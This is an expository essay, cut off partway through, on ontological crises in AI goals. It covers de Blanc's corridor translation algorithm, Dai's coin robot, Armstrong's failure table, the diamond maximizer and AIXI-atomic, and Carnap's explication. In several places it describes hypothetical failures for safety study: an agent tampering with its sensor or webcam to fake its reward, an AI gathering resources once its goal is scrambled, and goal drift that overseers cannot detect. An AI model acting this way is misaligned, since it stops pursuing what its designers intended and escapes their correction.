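# Ontological Crises in AI Goals and Academic Work on Conceptual Change and Ontology Mapping

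## What an ontological crisis is and what would count as an academic answer

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goals refer to things in one model of the world and the agent then adopts a different model in which those things do not appear, or appear only ambiguously. Peter de Blanc named the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). It matters for AI safety because designers write an AI system's goals in their own terms, while a system that learns may come to describe the world in different terms. Philosophers of science, knowledge engineers and decision theorists also study what happens when one set of concepts replaces another, though often without considering goals.

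In 2012 the computer engineer Wei Dai gave a simple example of the problem, a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model, the internal description it uses to predict the results of its actions, has everyday objects as its basic items, with high-school physics for the objects and rudimentary psychology for the owner and pets. The robot's goals are expressed as a utility function, a rule that gives each state in the model a number for how desirable it is, so that nine coins in the jar score higher than eight. Then a prankster "upgrades" the world model to modern particle physics. The utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colors as its input, so when it receives particles instead, it returns an error and the robot crashes.

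The coins are still under the sofa, and the new model describes them more accurately than the old one did, but the robot has no rule for getting from the new description to the number of coins. A crash is the milder outcome, because if the function had happened to accept the new inputs and return numbers for them, the robot would have kept pursuing something, and no error would have warned the owner.

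In philosophy, ontology is the study of what there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* explains that in computer science, an ontology is an inventory of what someone assumes to exist in some domain for a computational purpose, regardless of what ultimately exists. The usual short definition, from the computer scientist Tom Gruber, is an "explicit specification of a conceptualization". According to *Ontology (Definition)*, an entry on Gruber's website, AI researchers in the 1980s were already using the word for a theory of a modeled world. The robot has an ontology in this computational sense, namely the set of states, objects and properties in which its model describes the house. Saying that coins are missing from its new ontology means that the software has no entry for them, though there may still be plenty of coins.

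### Refinement, cross-cutting change and elimination

How much a change in concepts disrupts a goal depends on the kind of change. The mildest kind is refinement, in which each old category splits into finer ones and nothing else changes, but even refinement can require a decision about value. Suppose a child who picks mushrooms for dinner learns to tell field mushrooms from death caps. Each new category has exactly one parent, so the obvious way to update her goal is to give both kinds the value of their parent. She would then keep picking death caps, which are lethal. She valued both kinds equally only because she could not tell them apart, and her reason for wanting mushrooms applies only to field mushrooms.

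In a cross-cutting change, no old category is a union of new ones. Suppose a family that has always sorted its laundry by owner starts sorting it by washing temperature. Anna's clothes are now spread over several piles, each mixed with other people's clothes. For someone who knows only the piles, the goal of getting Anna's clothes clean by Friday has no exact counterpart. If seven of the ten garments in the 40-degree pile are hers, one can score that pile at 0.7 and wash the highest-scoring pile first. But if the machine has room for only five more garments, the score doesn't help choose which of the ten to wash, because they all have the same score.

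After an elimination, nothing in the new ontology corresponds to the old term. A child who leaves out a mince pie for Father Christmas learns that he does not exist, and no finer category replaces him. Philosophers call anyone who denies the existence of some type of thing an eliminativist about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives as examples Holbach, who in 1770 denied that anything in human psychology corresponds to the common notion of freedom, and, arguably, Hume on the self. Philosophers can disagree about whether a given change is an elimination. Unlike Holbach, some accept that people are physical systems and keep free will by revising the concept to fit.

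The upgrade to Dai's robot is a mix of refinement and elimination. It looks like a refinement when we compare whole states of the house, because "nine coins in the jar" covers an immense number of particle arrangements, and nearly every arrangement determines how many coins there are. In the software, it is an elimination, because the entry for coins is gone. The two views differ because nobody has written the function that maps particle arrangements to coin counts.

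We have reason to expect that function to be complicated. In *Special Sciences*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1974) granted that every monetary exchange has a true description in the vocabulary of physics. But he argued that a physical description covering all of them would be "wildly disjunctive", a long string of alternatives joined by "or", because some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills and some signing a check. An immortal "econophysicist" might compile the complete list once history was over, but only by listing every case, and the list would still leave out kinds of money that could have existed but never did.

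Fodor's argument concerns scientific laws and does not mention goals. He concluded that economics is unlikely to reduce to physics. But his point about possible money seems to apply to a utility function at least as strongly as to a law, because an agent uses the function to compare states it has not yet brought about. The robot could not use a list of all the coins now in the house to decide what to do with coins that arrive next week.

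### What can survive a change of concepts

Someone who reports that a change of concepts went well may mean any of five things:

- True predictions survive if the new model also predicts whatever the old one predicted correctly.
- Reference survives if the old words still pick out the same things in the world.
- Usefulness survives if people can do with the new concepts the jobs they did with the old.
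- Classification survives if things that belonged together before still belong together.
- Value survives if the agent still favors what its goals were meant to favor.

An ontological crisis puts the last of these in doubt, and none of the other four guarantees it. Predictions are the easiest to separate from value. Two robots can have identical world models while one collects coins and the other drops them down the drain.

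Keeping a goal attached to what its words refer to may not preserve the values behind it, although reference seems a better anchor because a goal about coins should stay attached to the things that "coin" names. For example, a vegetarian who has eaten fruit jelly for years might learn that it contains gelatin, which is made from animal skin and bone. To stay true to her belief that no animal should die for her dinner, she has to stop eating jelly, even though the word still refers to the same food.

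Usefulness always depends on the purpose. The laundry piles are now more useful to whoever runs the machine and less useful to Anna. One could require the purpose to be the agent's original goal, but then someone must already be able to recognize that goal in the new terms, which is what is in doubt.

Classification comes closest to value in the robot's case, because its utility function did little more than count the members of a class. But two rules for classifying objects can agree on all past cases and still disagree on future ones. Suppose one rule defines a coin as a disc struck by an official mint, and another defines it as a disc of a certain alloy with a certain stamp. The rules agree on every coin the robot has ever picked up, but disagree about a perfect forgery. A museum curator can wait until a forgery turns up to choose between them, but an agent that maximizes a number affects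 which things will exist. If forging coins takes less effort than finding them, a robot that uses the alloy and stamp rule will fill the jar with forgeries.

Value can also survive when most of the rest is lost. People once avoided marshes at dusk because they believed a bad air there caused fever. Modern medicine recognizes no such air, but the goal of not catching fever is unaffected, because the bad air was part of people's beliefs about how to reach the goal and not part of the goal itself. The same test applies when a child stops believing in Father Christmas. A child who wanted presents loses only a theory of where they come from, while a child who loved Father Christmas loses something the child valued for its own sake.

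### Dai's two doubts

Loss of faith in God is a common human example of an ontological crisis. Dai doubts that it is a severe one, or one at all, because removing gods from a believer's ontology leaves the self, other people and lifeless matter unchanged. The result could even be called the same ontology with the number of gods set to zero. The two ontologies are much closer to each other than either is to an ontology of microscopic particles.

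That argument may go further than Dai took it. If zero was always a possible number of gods, then the believer's goals already assigned some value to a godless world, presumably a low one, so losing faith is terrible news, though the goals remain well defined. But if "right" simply means "what God wills", the goals are undefined once there are no gods. Other believers consider God's displeasure so much worse than any other evil that their lesser preferences have never decided a serious choice, and now those preferences must decide every one. Dai's comparison is based on how much of the ontology disappears, but a better measure seems to be how much of the utility function depended on the missing part. By that measure, losing faith can be anything from a minor correction to a total loss of the believer's goals.

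Dai also doubts that a good translation from old goals to a new ontology has to exist. Students who take a first course in quantum mechanics do seem to keep their values, but on Dai's account this is because they never switch ontologies. They keep the everyday model and its values, and add some rules of thumb for using physics in limited circumstances. In the everyday model, pain is something like a label attached to a person, so nobody has to say which patterns of particles amount to pain, or to oneself. Dai thinks this approach is rather clever, but he does not expect it to work in a future where people may have vast numbers of copies of themselves or merge into group minds with no clear boundaries.

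People would then need a translation, and since many of them dislike moral arbitrariness, they would want a principled one. But evolution put the everyday model together piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to translate it into the terms of physics. In that case, Dai suggests, the problem has no solution and nihilism is a legitimate response. He thinks people dismiss this possibility too quickly, but he does not claim to have shown that it is true.

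It is easy to construct some translation. For example, the value of a particle arrangement could be defined as whatever number the old robot, with its old camera and software, would have produced on looking at it. This function is well defined, and nobody has to define a coin in terms of particles to use it. But it preserves every mistake the old camera made, so a good photograph of coins would be worth as much as the coins. If anything, there are too many translations, and the serious form of Dai's doubt is that nothing singles out one of them as right.

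*Ontology identification*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, attributes the nihilism to the way human desires evolved. They attach to the brain's built-in way of representing other people. When someone pictures a mere collection of atoms, those desires are not triggered, so the person concludes that nothing made of atoms can matter. If that is correct, the despair results from a missing translation and is not evidence that atoms cannot matter. This does not answer Dai, because it explains why the old desires fail to attach but not what they should attach to.

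### What to ask of each case

A full answer would be a procedure that takes an agent's old goals, old ontology and new ontology and returns new goals, together with a reason to believe that the new goals favor what the old ones were meant to favor. A useful partial answer would be a method for carrying reference or classification across a change in ontology, with an argument that value also carries over in some range of cases. A proof that no principled procedure exists would also be an answer, and would support Dai's view. Three questions help determine which of these, if any, a piece of academic work supplies.

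The five candidates above for what is carried over are easy to confuse, because they often occur together and "the concept survived" can mean any of them.

An experiment can show that a new model predicts better, but that kind of experiment can't show that an agent's new goals are the right successors to its old ones. The robot's owner can check for success by looking in the jar, but the robot has no such check, because the function that broke was its only standard of success. An AI system in doubt could ask its programmers, but as *Ontology identification* points out, "programmer" is also a term from the old ontology, and the system may be unsure how to find programmers in the new one.

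An edge case is something that the old concept never had to classify but that the new ontology makes visible. *Ontology identification* uses chimpanzees as an example. As long as people think of a person as an indivisible unit, "person" covers the humans they meet, and the question of chimpanzees hardly comes up. Once minds turn out to consist of parts, chimpanzees become an edge case because they have some of those parts. They have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language, but they can plan and perhaps feel empathy. Even if we knew all the facts about their brains, how much to care about them would remain an open question. The article calls attaching an old utility function to a new representation "utility rebinding", and claims that rebinding can decide questions of value while seeming only to redefine a term. For example, someone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions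 and cognitive abilities also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much a chimpanzee counts.

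## The corridor agent and the diamond maximizer

In 2011 de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tried to write a procedure that takes an agent's old goals and returns new ones. He reasoned that programmers who assign utilities by hand need an ontology they can understand, which usually means one they designed. But an agent that keeps such an ontology forever is not very powerful, so they will want it to be able to move to a better one. He planned for programmers to write the utility function once, over a model they understand, and for an algorithm to translate it into any other model the agent might adopt. He imagined translating it for a whole family of candidate models before anyone switches the agent on, but he developed the method using only two, an old ontology O₀ and a new one O₁.

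His motivating example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, and a quantum model may not include atoms at all. The algorithm works on much smaller worlds and does not handle this case.

### Two models of a corridor

De Blanc's ontologies are finite state models. Such a model has a finite set of hidden states, which the agent never observes directly. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to some state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The probability of each next state depends only on the action and the previous state, and the probability of each reading depends only on the current state. A model with n states, m actions and s possible readings has m transition matrices and one output matrix. The transition matrix Tˣ for action x is n × n, and its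 column for a given state lists the probabilities of moving to each state next. The output matrix A is s × n and lists the probability of each reading in each state.

In the test case, the agent starts with a model of a four-cell corridor. It can step left or right, and if it steps into an end wall, it stays where it is. Its sensor reports "left end", "right end" or "neither", so the two interior cells look the same. The agent's goal is to stand at the right end, so cell 4 has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five cells. Both models use the same actions and sensor readings, because de Blanc treats these as fixed properties of the agent's body. But the new model doesn't specify which old cell each new cell corresponds to.

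### The map from new states to old

De Blanc's translation map, φ, runs from the new ontology to the old one because the utility function U accepts only old states. For each new state, φ gives a probability distribution over old states, so it is a matrix with a row for every old state and a column for every new one. The agent scores a new state by averaging the utilities of the old states, weighted by the probabilities in the new state's column. The resulting utility function is U∘φ, which means applying φ first and then U.

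Any φ at all produces a well-defined utility function, including one that sends every new cell to the old right end and so leaves the agent with no reason to move. De Blanc therefore set three conditions:

1. φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabeling the states changes nothing.
2. If the two models are isomorphic, meaning that they are the same model with different labels, φ should be an isomorphism, which simply matches up the labels.
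3. If the two models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

De Blanc justifies the last condition by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble that reality and therefore the other model. This is convincing when a corridor turns out to be one cell longer, but less so when the old ontology was badly wrong or when the new one describes the same things at a very different level of detail, as when Dai's robot goes from coins to particles.

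To measure how close a map comes to an isomorphism, de Blanc combined two ideas. One is bisimulation, a notion from computer science, which here means that either model can simulate the other. This requires a second map, from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ even though it may not be a true inverse. To predict what action x does in the new model, we can translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the old model's transition matrix T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, the product of these matrices, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ (read from right to left), should be close to the new model's own matrix T₁ˣ. Likewise, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. Both models use the same sensor readings, which don't have to be translated back, so A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

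The other idea is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a probability distribution Q approximates another distribution P, which is treated as the truth. Its formula is D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q), summed over all outcomes. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. If an event is certain and Q gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is one bit. At one quarter it is two bits, and at zero it is infinite. De Blanc adds up the divergences of all the columns of a matrix, always taking P from the models' own matrices.

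The algorithm then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize this total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms. This must be a mistake, because the extra map would require multiplying a 5 × 4 matrix by a 3 × 4 one, which is undefined, and de Blanc's written description of the terms doesn't include it.

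The utility function U does not appear in this total. The algorithm first looks for the best translation between two ways of making predictions, then uses it to transfer the goal from one to the other.

### What the test showed

De Blanc searched for the minimum by hill-climbing, which means starting from random matrices and repeatedly making small changes that improve the total. The program found several local optima, which are results that no small change improves but which may not be the best possible. This was the best φ from 10 runs:

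| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor map to the ends of the old one, and the new middle cell maps almost equally to the two old interior cells. Since the goal gives value only to old cell 4, U∘φ is the bottom row of the table, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc had already judged this the most plausible answer, though he allowed, as a less plausible alternative, that the agent might stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected.

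But this goal was easy to translate. Only one cell in each model gives the "right end" reading, so the sensor terms are enough to match old cell 4 with new cell 5. A programmer could have written the goal as "get the right-end reading" and needed no map. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, similarly complains that the wider discussion usually relies on examples where it seems fairly obvious how humans would want to resolve the crisis.

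The sensor gives the same reading in both old interior cells, so its readings cannot determine how to translate a goal such as "stand in the second cell" into the new model. De Blanc did not work out this case, but the answer follows from his matrix. U is now (0, 1, 0, 0), so U∘φ is the second row of the table, (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The second cell keeps its full value, but the middle cell is now worth about half as much, although the original goal did not include it.

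Whether that is a mistake depends on why the programmer chose the second cell. If the agent's charger is one step from the left wall, the middle cell should be worth nothing. But the agent may have been meant to stand a third of the way along the corridor. In the new corridor, the second cell is a quarter of the way along and the middle cell is halfway, so giving some value to both would be reasonable. Neither model contains the programmer's reason, and a longer search would not find it. The entry of 0.503 reflects how well the old second cell stands in for the new middle cell when making predictions, and U∘φ turns that into value.

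The error can also change what the agent does. If it can reliably walk to the second cell, it will, because that cell is worth 1 and the middle cell is worth 0.503. But suppose the floor is slippery and the agent is in the middle cell with time for one more step. If it tries to reach the second cell, it is equally likely to get there or to slide on to the left end. Trying is worth 0.5 and staying is worth 0.503, so the agent stays, even though the middle cell may be useless.

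De Blanc also noted that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original state. This is a fair description for the old model's interior cells, each of which returns to itself with a probability of about 0.85. But the new model's middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to return as either one of its neighbors. Predictions made through the old model are also inaccurate. An agent in new cell 2 that steps right is certain to arrive in cell 3, but translating through the old model gives cell 3 a probability of only 0.283 and cell 4 a probability of 0.715. Some error is unavoidable, because a model with two interior cells cannot fully simulate one with three.

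The method preserves predictions as well as it can. In the test, it also preserved the classification of cells by what the sensor reports there. The goal "stand at the right end" carried over because it depended on nothing else.

### Why not define goals on sensor readings?

If the "right end" goal could have been defined on sensor readings, perhaps every goal should be. The set of possible sequences of readings, or percepts, stays the same however the agent models the world, so a goal defined on percepts never needs translating. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has a goal of this kind, since it always tries to maximize the numbers that arrive through its reward channel. Hutter's introduction to AIXI is the only work de Blanc cites.

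De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. The agent may also try to manipulate the external system that produces the signal. In the corridor, an agent whose goal is to get the right-end reading has as much reason to tamper with its sensor as to walk to the end. But de Blanc's own method still depends on the sensors, since it relies partly on their readings to link the two models. He leaves open what to do if someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors.

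He also acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, applies only to finite state models, and would take too much computation for large ones. Further work would have to handle continuous models and models with time steps of different lengths. He also doubts his separation of uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about which state the world is in. A programmer might instead specify a single model, give utilities to only some of its states, and leave the agent to generalize to the rest. Since humans also go through ontological crises, he suggests finding out how they reinterpret their values.

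### Objections to the map

The first LessWrong replies to *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* were skeptical. One reader agreed that the problem was important but thought that changing ontologies involves so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric, so swapping the truth and the approximation generally gives a different number. This reader wondered whether an agent using it would behave erratically as its ontology changed.

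The asymmetry has some merit, because it heavily penalizes a translation that rules out things that really happen. The equal weighting of columns may be a more serious problem. An error about a cell the agent values is penalized no more than an error about a cell it will never visit, so the search does not prioritize getting the valued states right.

Thomas Colthurst raised two objections, which he called a small quibble and a big one, in a post he wrote in 2013 and shared on LessWrong in 2018. The small quibble is that the agent should not have to construct φ, because evidence strong enough to make it change its ontology would usually also suggest a mapping. For example, special relativity limits relative velocities to the speed of light, but it also gives rules for combining velocities and for calculating how an acceleration changes them. This seems right for theories that scientists develop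 as corrections of earlier ones. It is less clear for a learning system that finds a better predictor by searching through a huge number of candidates, since the new predictor might come with no account of how it relates to the old model.

The main objection is that U∘φ may not be what the agent should want, even when φ is correct. Suppose an agent thinks that a line has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and values each position at its number. It then discovers that there are a hundred positions, ten inside each old one. The natural φ divides the new position's number by ten and rounds down. Value now rises only once every ten positions, where we would expect it to rise steadily. Positions 90 to 99 are all worth 9, so an agent at 90 has no reason to go further, although the original goal was to reach the far end.

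A reader replied that de Blanc's φ is probabilistic, so its values need not jump. The corridor example supports this. Suppose the old cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that further right is always better. De Blanc's matrix gives the new cells values of 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3, which puts the middle cell almost exactly halfway between its neighbors. But the same averaging gave the middle cell half value when the goal was to stand in the second old cell. φ averages in the same way for both goals, although averaging is right for a goal that comes in degrees and can be wrong for a goal that singles out one place.

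Colthurst proposes that the designer give the agent a prior over utility functions, specifying in advance which ones are more plausible. The agent would then choose the most plausible function that keeps the average value within each old state the same as before. On the hundred-position line, a function that rises by one tenth per position, shifted down by 0.45, preserves these averages. Colthurst calls the source of the prior "meta-preferences", and suggests that they might favor functions that are smooth, symmetric or simple. He admits that naming them does not explain how to construct them. If a robot is risk-averse about one resource and later discovers another, only its meta-preferences, or what it learns about whether one resource can replace the other, could make it risk-averse about the new one too. He thinks there is no predetermined right answer about how cautious it should be.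 Under his proposal, the designer still has to make a judgment about value, but makes it before the crisis.

### Armstrong's table of failures

In October 2011 the mathematician Stuart Armstrong asked what would happen if methods like de Blanc's failed. He imagined an AI that has to maximize pleasure over time and believes in Newtonian physics, where time is the same for everyone. After it discovers relativity, "over time" could mean several things, and depending on how the goal carries over, the AI might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light or forbid them to move. Armstrong sorted the possible failures by how much of the goal survives:

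| Type of crisis | Armstrong's notes | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can no longer understand the world | Very unlikely | None |
| Its utility function is completely scrambled and it cannot influence the result | Uncertain how likely | Low |
| Its utility function is scrambled but it can influence the result | People may be able to detect the change | Very high |
| Its utility function has a lot of noise added | Hard to detect | Maximal |
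| Its utility function has some noise added | Small chance of not being so bad; some precautions may still work | High |

Armstrong considers the worst case to be an AI whose new goals resemble the old ones but with a lot of noise, because people would find the change hard to notice. On this view, larger changes can be less dangerous. An AI that can no longer understand anything is harmless, and people might at least notice if an AI had bizarre new goals. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis*, the forum's index page on the subject, similarly warns that changes could go undetected until they go wrong. The half-valued cell in the corridor is a harmless example from the bottom row of the table.

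These ratings are informal guesses, and commenters disputed the reassuring ones in particular. Armstrong expected an AI that could not influence its utility to become catatonic. One commenter thought it would more likely gather resources to find out whether it could influence its utility after all. Another pointed out that parts of the system might keep working when the top-level goal no longer made sense. A component that manages memory, for example, could keep pursuing its own narrow task and end up directing the whole system. Designers would then have to build in a safe shutdown.

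Another, more basic objection in the same discussion was that if programmers write an AI's utility function in the same ontology as its prior (its starting assumptions about which worlds are possible), the AI can never abandon that ontology. It could only become more and more confused or find a way to explain its observations in the old terms. Either way, its utility function would still apply exactly as before, though it might no longer correspond to reality as the programmers intended. De Blanc's agent, by contrast, explicitly switches from one ontology to another.

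### Why diamonds?

A thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, shows what could happen to an agent of this kind. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), he asked how to specify an agent that would create about as much diamond as is physically possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. If even this goal is extremely hard to give to an agent, then the complexity of human values cannot be the only reason it is hard to give an AI the right goals. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, commented that he doubted the diamond problem was much easier than the one people really care about.

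Yudkowsky also defined the goal so that it would not depend on old physics. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in diamond, measured as an interval in relativistic spacetime. Armstrong's pleasure maximizer went wrong because it lacked such a definition. But Yudkowsky could write his only because he already knew about relativity and nuclear physics.

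In the simplest version of the problem, the agent has unlimited computing power, runs on a computer separate from the world it models, and never meets another agent like itself. Yudkowsky thinks the main remaining difficulty is then ontology identification, which means finding the things the goal refers to within whatever world model the agent uses.

### Where would AIXI keep its diamonds?

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a companion article, starts with an attempt to turn AIXI into a diamond maximizer. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs and rewards. Each hypothesis is in effect a computer program that takes AIXI's actions as input and predicts what AIXI will sense next. Programs that have predicted well get more weight. A finite version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than l bits that run in less than time t.

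Suppose AIXI uses programs to predict the bits that will arrive from a webcam. We know that a program's output is a prediction of those bits, but we don't know what anything inside the program means. One of the best predictors might contain a model of the world that is accurate to the level of atoms, but we would not know the model's format or where in it to look for the number of diamonds. Another might predict the bits by simulating a large universe in which an intelligent civilization evolves and calculates what they will be. To count diamonds in that case, our utility function would have to find the civilization in the program and decode its thoughts, and even this would work only if the civilization had already worked out how much diamond there is in the world outside the simulation.

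So the programmer can define "diamond" only in terms of the predicted input. But if AIXI's goal is to receive pictures of diamonds, it can build a device that takes over the webcam and shows it such pictures. De Blanc's objection to goals about percepts therefore applies fully.

### An agent that allows only classical atoms

The obvious fix is to restrict the hypotheses to ones that we can read. Arbital gives the example of programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei, and who build AIXI-atomic, which considers only simulated universes of classical atoms. In each simulation, a carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function measures diamond by counting the objects of type 6 whose lists contain exactly four other objects of type 6. We also have to assume, among other things, that some rules of classical physics reproduce everything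 the programmers have observed so far, and that there is a known way to work out what AIXI-atomic's webcam would show in each simulated universe.

The agent then works as we would want. For each possible action, it runs the simulated universes forward, counts the diamond in each, and averages the counts, weighting each by its universe's probability. It chooses the action with the highest average and revises the probabilities as it makes new observations.

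If AIXI-atomic runs in our universe, where atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, its webcam will eventually show experiments that no simple arrangement of classical atoms can explain. Humans in that position changed their theory of atoms, but AIXI-atomic has no other theory to change to. The simplest hypothesis it can find is that it lives in a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam's input. The agent then tries to maximize diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Arbital notes that the resulting behavior is not obvious, but there is little reason to expect it to produce diamonds in our universe.

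This agent never has an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, since its ontology never changes and its utility function always returns a number. The commenter was right that such an agent cannot abandon its ontology, but the agent still fails because keeping the old ontology does not ensure that its goal still refers to the diamonds the programmers meant.

The article points out that this failure could be described equally well as a mistake about facts or as a strange preference. Suppose that another agent believes universes made of quarks are possible but gives them all the same utility, whatever happens in them. None of its actions can make those universes better or worse, so it acts only for the sake of universes made of classical atoms, just as AIXI-atomic does. We could not tell from their behavior which agent cannot conceive of real diamonds and which doesn't care about them.

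Nobody today would build an agent that knew only nineteenth-century physics, and the article concedes that a version based on quantum mechanics might avoid this particular failure. But people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something more fundamental may underlie them. The problem could also arise long before an AI discovers any new physics. A realistic agent would model the world at different levels of detail, thinking about wings when designing an airplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds without learning anything new about what they are, and that would be enough to break a utility function tied to the old representation.

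### Rebinding the goal

Intuitively, an agent that wants diamonds and discovers nuclear physics should decide that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and keep pursuing diamonds. This is the utility rebinding described earlier, and Yudkowsky elsewhere calls this kind of move "rescuing the utility function". De Blanc's U∘φ is a candidate formula for it in finite state models, so Arbital's claim that there are no candidate formulas is too strong if taken literally. But each state in de Blanc's model represents the whole world and has no parts, so it contains no carbon atom that a formula could redefine.

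The article suggests restricting the hypotheses less severely, to a language rich enough to describe any world the agent might be in but structured enough for a programmer to search. If the language represented causes, for example, the programmer could try to identify diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The hope is that the best model in such a language would include diamond as a natural category. If it didn't, the agent might explain the world by describing a computer that runs some other program, and its model would be as unreadable to the programmer as AIXI's predictors.

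If all of this worked, the agent could reliably find the carbon atoms in its new model. It would also know about neutrons, and so about carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12. Carbon-14 is heavier but forms the same kind of chemical bonds, so it can replace carbon-12 in a diamond. The old utility function counted carbon atoms without distinguishing isotopes, because the programmers had never heard of them. As with chimpanzees, whether carbon-14 counts as carbon is a question of value that the facts alone do not settle.

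People who want diamonds for different reasons would disagree about whether carbon-14 should count as carbon. A collector who wants diamonds to last might object that carbon-14 is radioactive and that half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Someone who needs a hard cutting edge for next week's work has no such reason to care. Yudkowsky's definition allows "any number of neutrons", so it includes carbon-14 for as long as it remains carbon. He could settle the question only because he knew about isotopes and chose an answer. An agent that redefines carbon for itself also has to choose which isotopes to include.

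Arbital therefore suggests separating the formal part of the problem from the treatment of edge cases. The formal part would be to attach the old goal at least to carbon-12, as if there were no other isotopes. The agent would then need a way to notice doubtful cases and ask about them. De Blanc's matrix hints at how it might do this. The column for the new middle cell is split between two old cells, and an agent could treat a split column as a sign that it should ask. But this would probably not catch carbon-14. Within the terms of the old atomic model, carbon-14 behaves just like any other carbon, so a map based on behavior would send it to "carbon" with near certainty, and the agent would have no sign that it should ask.

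## Fish, whales and Carnap's explication

An agent that decides what "carbon" will mean from now on is replacing a rough concept with a more exact one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication and set out the method in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The old concept is the explicandum and its replacement is the explicatum. Carnap was mostly interested in concepts scientists and logicians use, such as probability, and not in what happens to a goal or rule already written with the old word.

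The work starts before the replacement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains, whoever explicates a concept first has to clarify it, using examples and informal explanations to single out which uses of it matter and for what purpose. When the logician Alfred Tarski explicated "true", he meant the word as it occurs in "true sentence" and left "true friend" alone. The explicatum then has to meet four requirements, each to a sufficient degree:

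- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern its use and connect it to other well-defined concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people to state many general laws or, if it is a logical concept, theorems.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

*On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) works through Carnap's example of "warmer". Before thermometers, people called one thing warmer than another if it felt warmer. Temperature is similar to this older concept, because the thing that feels warmer usually has the higher temperature. Thermometers supply exact rules for using the concept of temperature, which appears in laws such as the ideal gas law. Both the rules and the laws are simple.

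The word "usually" allows for exceptions, and some of them matter a great deal to a goal. On a frosty morning, an iron bench feels much colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, because iron draws heat from the body faster. Someone who wants a warm seat and adopts temperature as her measure no longer has a reason to prefer the wooden bench. But someone who keeps milk cool so that it won't turn sour does better with a thermometer than by touch. Explicating warmth as temperature preserves the goal only if the person cared about something other than the sensation.

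Replacing the everyday concept of "fish" changes how even clear cases are classified. People used to count whales and seals as fish. Zoologists found that they could say much more about a narrower group, the cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills all their lives, so they adopted a concept that excludes whales and seals. Gustafsson (2007) relates that Carnap used the Latin word *Piscis* for the new concept to distinguish it from the everyday one. Carnap thought that the zoologists had changed a rule of the language, and that discoveries about animals had given them a good reason to do so, but not that they had corrected a factual mistake about whales. Gustafsson adds that such differences are the point of the method, since nobody gains by replacing a defective concept with one that has the same defects.

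This is a cross-cutting change for the old concept of fish, at least if the new classes are *Piscis* and mammals. The old class included some mammals but not others, so no combination of the new classes equals it. Someone who knows only that a barrel holds oil from a mammal can't tell whether people would once have called it fish oil.

None of Carnap's criteria concerns what people want from fish. According to Pinder, interpreters usually take Carnap to have ranked fruitfulness highest, and a concept is fruitful in his sense to the extent that it supports laws. An agent that adopted the method unchanged would choose its concepts for the laws they support, and any goal written with the old word would take on the word's new meaning.

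### Three barrels of whale oil

In 1818 a New York jury had to interpret a rule of this sort. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, the state legislature wanted to protect the public from contaminated oil, so it required sellers to have all fish oil gauged, inspected and branded. Inspectors could collect a penalty of $25 a barrel from anyone who failed to comply. Samuel Judd bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil, and when an inspector named James Maurice sued him for the penalty, Judd argued that whale oil is not fish oil.

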